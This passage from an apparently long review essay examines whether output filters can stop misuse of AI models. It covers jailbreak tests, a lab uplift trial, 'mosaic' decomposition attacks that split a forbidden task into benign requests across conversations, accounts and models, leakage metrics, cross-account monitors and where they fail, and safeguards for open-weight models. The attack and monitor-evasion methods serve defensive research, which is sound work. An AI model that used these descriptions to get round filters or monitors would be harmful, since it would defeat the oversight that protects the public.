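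Glukhov and colleagues conclude that attackers have general methods they can adapt to get past "any possible instantiated censorship mechanisms", and they ask the field to assess carefully how severe a breach would be. The argument that filters need only make misuse harder is weakest when a single breach could do severe harm. If a filter stops 95% of requests for fraudulent emails, there will be fewer fraudulent emails, and the provider can count that as a success. If a filter lets through a complete recipe for a pandemic virus, however, the provider can close the account that received it but cannot take the recipe back, and one competent reader may be enough to start a pandemic.

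Sharma and colleagues argue that text alone seldom makes a novice dangerous. In their view, a non-expert needs detailed help with nearly every step, and that help must be reliable because the person cannot check it. A universal jailbreak would meet those conditions, but a leak of two or three answers would not. This reasonably describes one kind of attacker. However, a trained biologist stuck on a single step needs only one answer, and participants in the 2025 test did extract some harmful information. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks cannot show that the filter would have stopped the biologist.

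### How much harm a leak does

Tests of filters measure how often forbidden text gets out, but finding out what people can do with that text takes a different kind of experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public one so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the second group had roughly what a universal jailbreak would have given them.

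AI did not help people finish the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models' suggestions for genetic sequences and reagents were often wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. AI may have helped with parts of the work. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

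Only nine people finished across the two groups, so the trial could have missed a real difference in completion. It is still good evidence that a total failure of the filters in mid-2025 would not have enabled many novices to do a virologist's lab work within two months. The result may not hold for the far more capable models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues call for further physical tests as models and their users improve. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, or about malware, where a model's output can do damage without anyone having to learn laboratory skills.

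The trial shows why reliability alone does not determine whether a filter is good enough. In Amer, Kinczel and Long's formula, the expected loss depends on both the success rate and the harm per success. A 5% leak rate might therefore be acceptable for a model that gives novices the wrong reagents but reckless for one that gives them the right ones.

### A guarantee or a tolerated rate

The two sides disagree mainly about what standard filters should meet. If a provider must be able to guarantee that no user will ever obtain a certain text, the failures of Anthropic's classifiers show that they fail this test, and the proofs explain why a better detector of the same kind might fail it too. If the provider only needs to keep misuse below some level, the proofs set no minimum average error that would rule this out, so whether a filter achieves it has to be measured. Glukhov and colleagues conceded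 in 2024 that the field might settle for empirical evidence of safety.

Amer, Kinczel and Long recommend that, instead of requiring a system never to output some harmful thing, a rule should set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and name someone to review the mistakes. They ask anyone proposing a safeguard to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectations. They also ask for an account of the safeguard's drawbacks, since a filter that blocks too much may withhold a warning or a remedy. By these standards, Anthropic's 2026 result is a measurement of reliability on weapons questions, against paid testers who together had about 1,700 hours.

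The rule is still hard to satisfy when stated this way. Finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in 66,000, and that bound applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. Where a single leak could kill a great many people, the tolerable rate may be far lower than any practical test could confirm. This seems the best remaining argument for what Glukhov and colleagues demand, and it does not depend on Rice's theorem or on encryption. Someone who accepts that guarantees are unavailable could reasonably conclude from it that the most dangerous capabilities should not be on general release.

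The leading companies now make adequate safeguards a condition of release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before certain training runs continue. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", and it was writing about training, not filters. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release. Outside parties test the protections against misuse, and OpenAI had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.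 A company making a safety case argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, a weaker claim than proof that nothing can go wrong, but one the company can be held to.

Anthropic applied the same reasoning to filters. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage but conflates the pause with a six-week delay in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly describes the training delay as a separate step, meant mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment.

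The pause is awkward for a simple version of the layers argument, in which a weak filter is a reason to strengthen the other layers and go ahead with the release. Anthropic evidently did not think that account bans and monitoring could compensate for a weak filter. Its decision also implies that the tolerable error rate falls as models improve, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor, even if nobody has found a new way to break it.

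## Harmless answers that add up to harm, and open-weight models

### Mosaic prompting

A filter can classify every exchange correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in the laws that forbid his fictional robots from injuring people. Several robots each carry out an errand that looks innocent, and together the errands poison someone. Glukhov and colleagues cite this loophole as very similar to mosaic prompting, their third argument against filters.

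The argument starts from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and their arrangement. A forbidden text w can be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each eᵢ is a permitted text and S is the structure, the plan for fitting the parts together. A user asks for each part in a separate conversation and assembles them at home. Neither w nor S ever passes through the filter, so it has nothing to block. Undecidability and encryption make it hard to judge a string, but here the filter judges every string correctly. Reading the prompt as well seldom helps, since a request for a harmless part usually looks harmless too.

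Taken to the extreme, the argument is too broad, because any harmful text can be built from single letters, which every useful model must produce. A user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the user must know both the structure and the questions that will produce the parts, which "may not always be the case". They say that the practical risk needs assessing case by case, and note that other researchers have built phishing attacks this way.

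"LLM Censorship" also calls defence against mosaic prompting "in most cases futile", which is stronger than its argument supports. The argument shows that a filter on single exchanges cannot stop people from combining answers, but not how much they learn by doing so, which could be nothing, as with the letters, or nearly everything.

### Measuring what a user learns

Four of the paper's five authors, with Ziwen Han in place of Gal, tried to measure this in a follow-up, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* tries to learn something forbidden from answers that may all be permitted, and can succeed to varying degrees.

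Their measure of success is

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)],

where p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after questioning the model. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p(after) corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02, because an attacker who is still 99% sure of something else has learned little of use.

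The researchers took questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They kept 744 questions that at least one filter model would have flagged if a user had asked them directly. A small language model acted as the attacker and could question a much larger model up to six times, with filters between the two. The researchers measured the probability the small model gave to each answer option before and after this questioning. They compared PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak, with an attack that split the question into parts.

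In the ICLR version, splitting leaked more on average than the jailbreak across four larger models, and it set off the filters less often. That version shows the comparison only in charts. The preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), covered fewer models but gives the averages:

| Attacker model and subject | Leakage from splitting | Leakage from jailbreak | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
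| Mistral-7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama-8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the two methods were equally good. It is below the usual threshold of 0.05 in three of the four comparisons. It is not in the second, although the preprint states without qualification that splitting "significantly outperforms" the jailbreak.

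Splitting also failed on some questions about a single fact. There were no simpler facts to reason from, and the attacker model sometimes just sent the forbidden question itself. Splitting helps much more when an answer follows from several pieces of ordinary knowledge than when the dangerous part is a single number or name.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that robustness, meaning resistance to jailbreaks, provides "a false sense of safety". This is a fair criticism of how companies test models. A model that never states anything forbidden would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test, no matter how much an attacker could infer from its answers.

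### The cost of a guarantee

A provider that wanted a guarantee would have to cap how much anyone could expect to learn. Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this, adapted from a survey technique that protects respondents' privacy. The mechanism returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty string. If ε is the cap and L is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak, then t = ε/L, or 1 if ε is greater than L.

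If L is 0.5 and the cap is 0.1, the mechanism answers 20% of the time. If the cap has to cover ten independent queries, their leakage adds up, so each may leak only 0.01 and the mechanism answers 2% of the time. Someone who asks ten questions would then get an average of 0.2 answers. Honest users lose the same share of the model's usefulness on every question where the provider applies the mechanism.

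Roughly, a second theorem shows that under any mechanism that meets the cap, an honest user can learn a lot only about topics that overlap little with the forbidden knowledge. This would restrict a vaccine researcher, who needs many of the same facts as someone making a biological weapon.

These results make the trade-off clear, but they are not yet a usable defence. L is a worst case over every question and everything an attacker might already know, and the theorems give no way to calculate it for a real model. The cap also applies only to a fixed number of queries, which an attacker with enough accounts can exceed. The ICLR version moved the mechanism from the main text to an appendix.

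Glukhov and colleagues take differential privacy as their model. Researchers once tried to protect people in databases by removing their names, then found that combinations of harmless details could still identify them. Differential privacy instead adds a measured amount of noise, so that no individual's data affects the results much. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change of approach in AI safety. This is harder because an AI company has no complete list of dangerous conclusions, whereas the owner of a database knows which records to protect.

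### Harder questions and combinations of models

The first objection to the experiment is that WMDP is a weak proxy for real harm. Glukhov and colleagues note that experts did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the follow-up's choice of questions. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so the test was poorly suited to measuring whether an attack gets past a refusal. Across ten models, scores on WMDP's biology questions had a correlation of only 0.11 with general ability in biology.

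They built a harder test of 50 biology questions, chosen from 4,800 candidates. Safety-trained models refused these questions, weak models usually got them wrong, and several strong models willing to answer them all gave the same answer. GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly, 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks and 50.6% under an improved form of splitting. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a simple jailbreak did slightly better than splitting, at 67.3% against 65.6%.

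The criticism exposed a flaw in the evidence and supplied better evidence for much the same conclusion. But the new questions are also multiple-choice, and choosing the right option is very different from making something, as the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found.

In these experiments, a weak model chose the smaller questions and combined the answers. Glukhov and colleagues had limited their argument to users who know how the parts fit together, but that limit matters less if a model can work that out for them.

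Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) reached a similar idea at about the same time in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They have a capable, well-behaved model do the hard but harmless parts of a task, and a weaker model without safeguards do the easy but harmful parts. The combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. Jones and colleagues infer that even a perfectly aligned model could enable misuse without ever producing a malicious output. If they are right, the problem affects safety training as well as the filters meant to back it up.

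The division of labour also works for longer tasks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave difficult security exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It solved none with a standard set-up, but between 36.7% and 40.0% when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task.

### Monitoring across requests and accounts

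A provider can try to catch harm that comes from combining harmless answers by looking at the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this is impossible when the parts are spread over conversations, accounts and models. Researchers have since tested how far that is true. Those who cite the group's work usually cite the follow-up, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, rather than the censorship paper. Examples are the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues and the most relevant later theorem.

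Filters clearly need to consider the parts of a task together. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts and showed each part separately to three filter models. The filters labelled about 97% of the parts benign, which was mostly correct because the researchers had designed the parts to be benign.

Monitors do much better when they can read a whole conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on records of AI agents at work, scoring each set-up on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of harmful from harmless cases. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split-up tasks. But every monitor did poorly at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack.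 An alarm is too late if the agent has already sent off stolen passwords, and an alarm at the first innocent request interrupts legitimate work.

A monitor can also follow a user across conversations. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues had a monitor keep each user's most suspicious prompts and judge them together. For the larger of two monitoring models, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 on the same scale. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by hiding the relevant requests among harmless ones.

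Attackers can also use several accounts. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets, splitting the operation into tasks that looked like routine defensive work. The company later uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. It groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. In simulated traffic, it caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with negligible delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew.

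In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise fragments of the same malicious goal in a stream of anonymous requests, without using any account information. The system detected more than 76% of malicious goals while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

Four months later, the same lead author published a much less hopeful result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers several accounts that each request one part of a harmful task. The accounts might belong to strangers, or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere. The provider's records could be identical in the two cases, so any monitor that relies on them must respond the same way to both. This result turns the mosaic argument into a theorem that, unlike Rice's theorem, does not require idealised computers.

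The provider can still stop some attackers by blocking some honest users, and Sun and colleagues give a formula for this tradeoff. Suppose attackers use new accounts that look like everyone else's, and 5% of ordinary tasks involve the least common part the attack needs. If the provider is willing to block 1% of ordinary requests, the formula implies it can stop at most 20% of attacks when users get one try at each request. If users get five tries, the limit falls to about 4%.

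By the same formula, the provider can stop mosaic prompting if one of the parts is rare enough in ordinary use. If the least common part came up in only 0.1% of ordinary tasks, the provider could refuse it to everyone and stay within the same budget. Mosaic prompting is therefore hardest to stop where every part is common, as in much of programming. The theorem doesn't settle whether building a biological weapon always requires some step that few honest people ask about.

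Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 programming tasks, including adapted versions of *TwinGate* and of Brown and colleagues' grouping method. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. No defence reliably stopped the attacks within those limits. The experiments do not measure how common such attacks are, because the tasks were synthetic and public data do not show how often real users pool answers. Sun and colleagues suggest measures that give defences more information or make attacks harder, such as reliable identity checks, charges for new accounts and restrictions on tools. All of these make a service less private or harder to use.

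### Models without a provider in between

"LLM Censorship" assumes that a company runs the model on its own computers, where it can filter inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer and remove any filter that came with it. The paper's impossibility proofs are irrelevant once the filter is removed, because they are about the limits of filtering.

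Open models also limit what filters on closed models can prevent. Glukhov and colleagues listed publicly available models among the places where a user might collect the parts, and the experiment with gpt-oss-120b shows that an open model can do the planning as well. The closed model's provider then sees only the requests for parts. For easier tasks, the attacker may not need a closed model. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that internet searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most existing safety tests. A filter on a closed model matters most for tasks that open models cannot yet do, and each better open release leaves fewer of them.

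The main counterargument is that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with the internet and other existing technology. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that research was not yet sufficient to judge the added risk. Glukhov and colleagues cite the paper in the follow-up as a criticism of vague claims about threats, though it was not written as a reply to them. The leakage measure is also marginal, because it counts only what the attacker learns beyond what they already believed.

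Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it has a weakness similar to the one mosaic prompting exploits. Each new open model may add little risk beyond the last one, so every release could pass the test while the total risk grows a great deal. Mistakes are also harder to correct with open models, because a company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas it can retrain a filter when somebody finds a flaw.

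Developers can instead try to build safeguards into the weights. Training a model to refuse is the weakest method, because users can remove the refusals. *TwinGate* used versions of three open models with the refusals removed to get models that would split up harmful requests.

A second method, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In their follow-up, Glukhov and colleagues applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's score fell from 81.9% to 44.2% on the WMDP biology questions and from 82.4% to 76.0% on a test of general knowledge. Splitting questions still extracted information about as effectively as before. The researchers lacked the resources to search for the best settings, so a more careful attempt might have done better.

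A third approach is to avoid teaching the model dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including Gal, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They also showed no loss of unrelated abilities. This is good evidence that filtering works for small models and one kind of knowledge, but a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data.

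More recent evidence is limited. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the open model Apertus gave no useful information in tests on military and other dual-use knowledge, even after its developers removed its refusals. The developers used their own test cases, and a model can also fail to give useful information because it is not very capable.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their models, though trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A user could therefore collect facts from a closed model, one permitted answer at a time, and give them to a filtered open model to put together.
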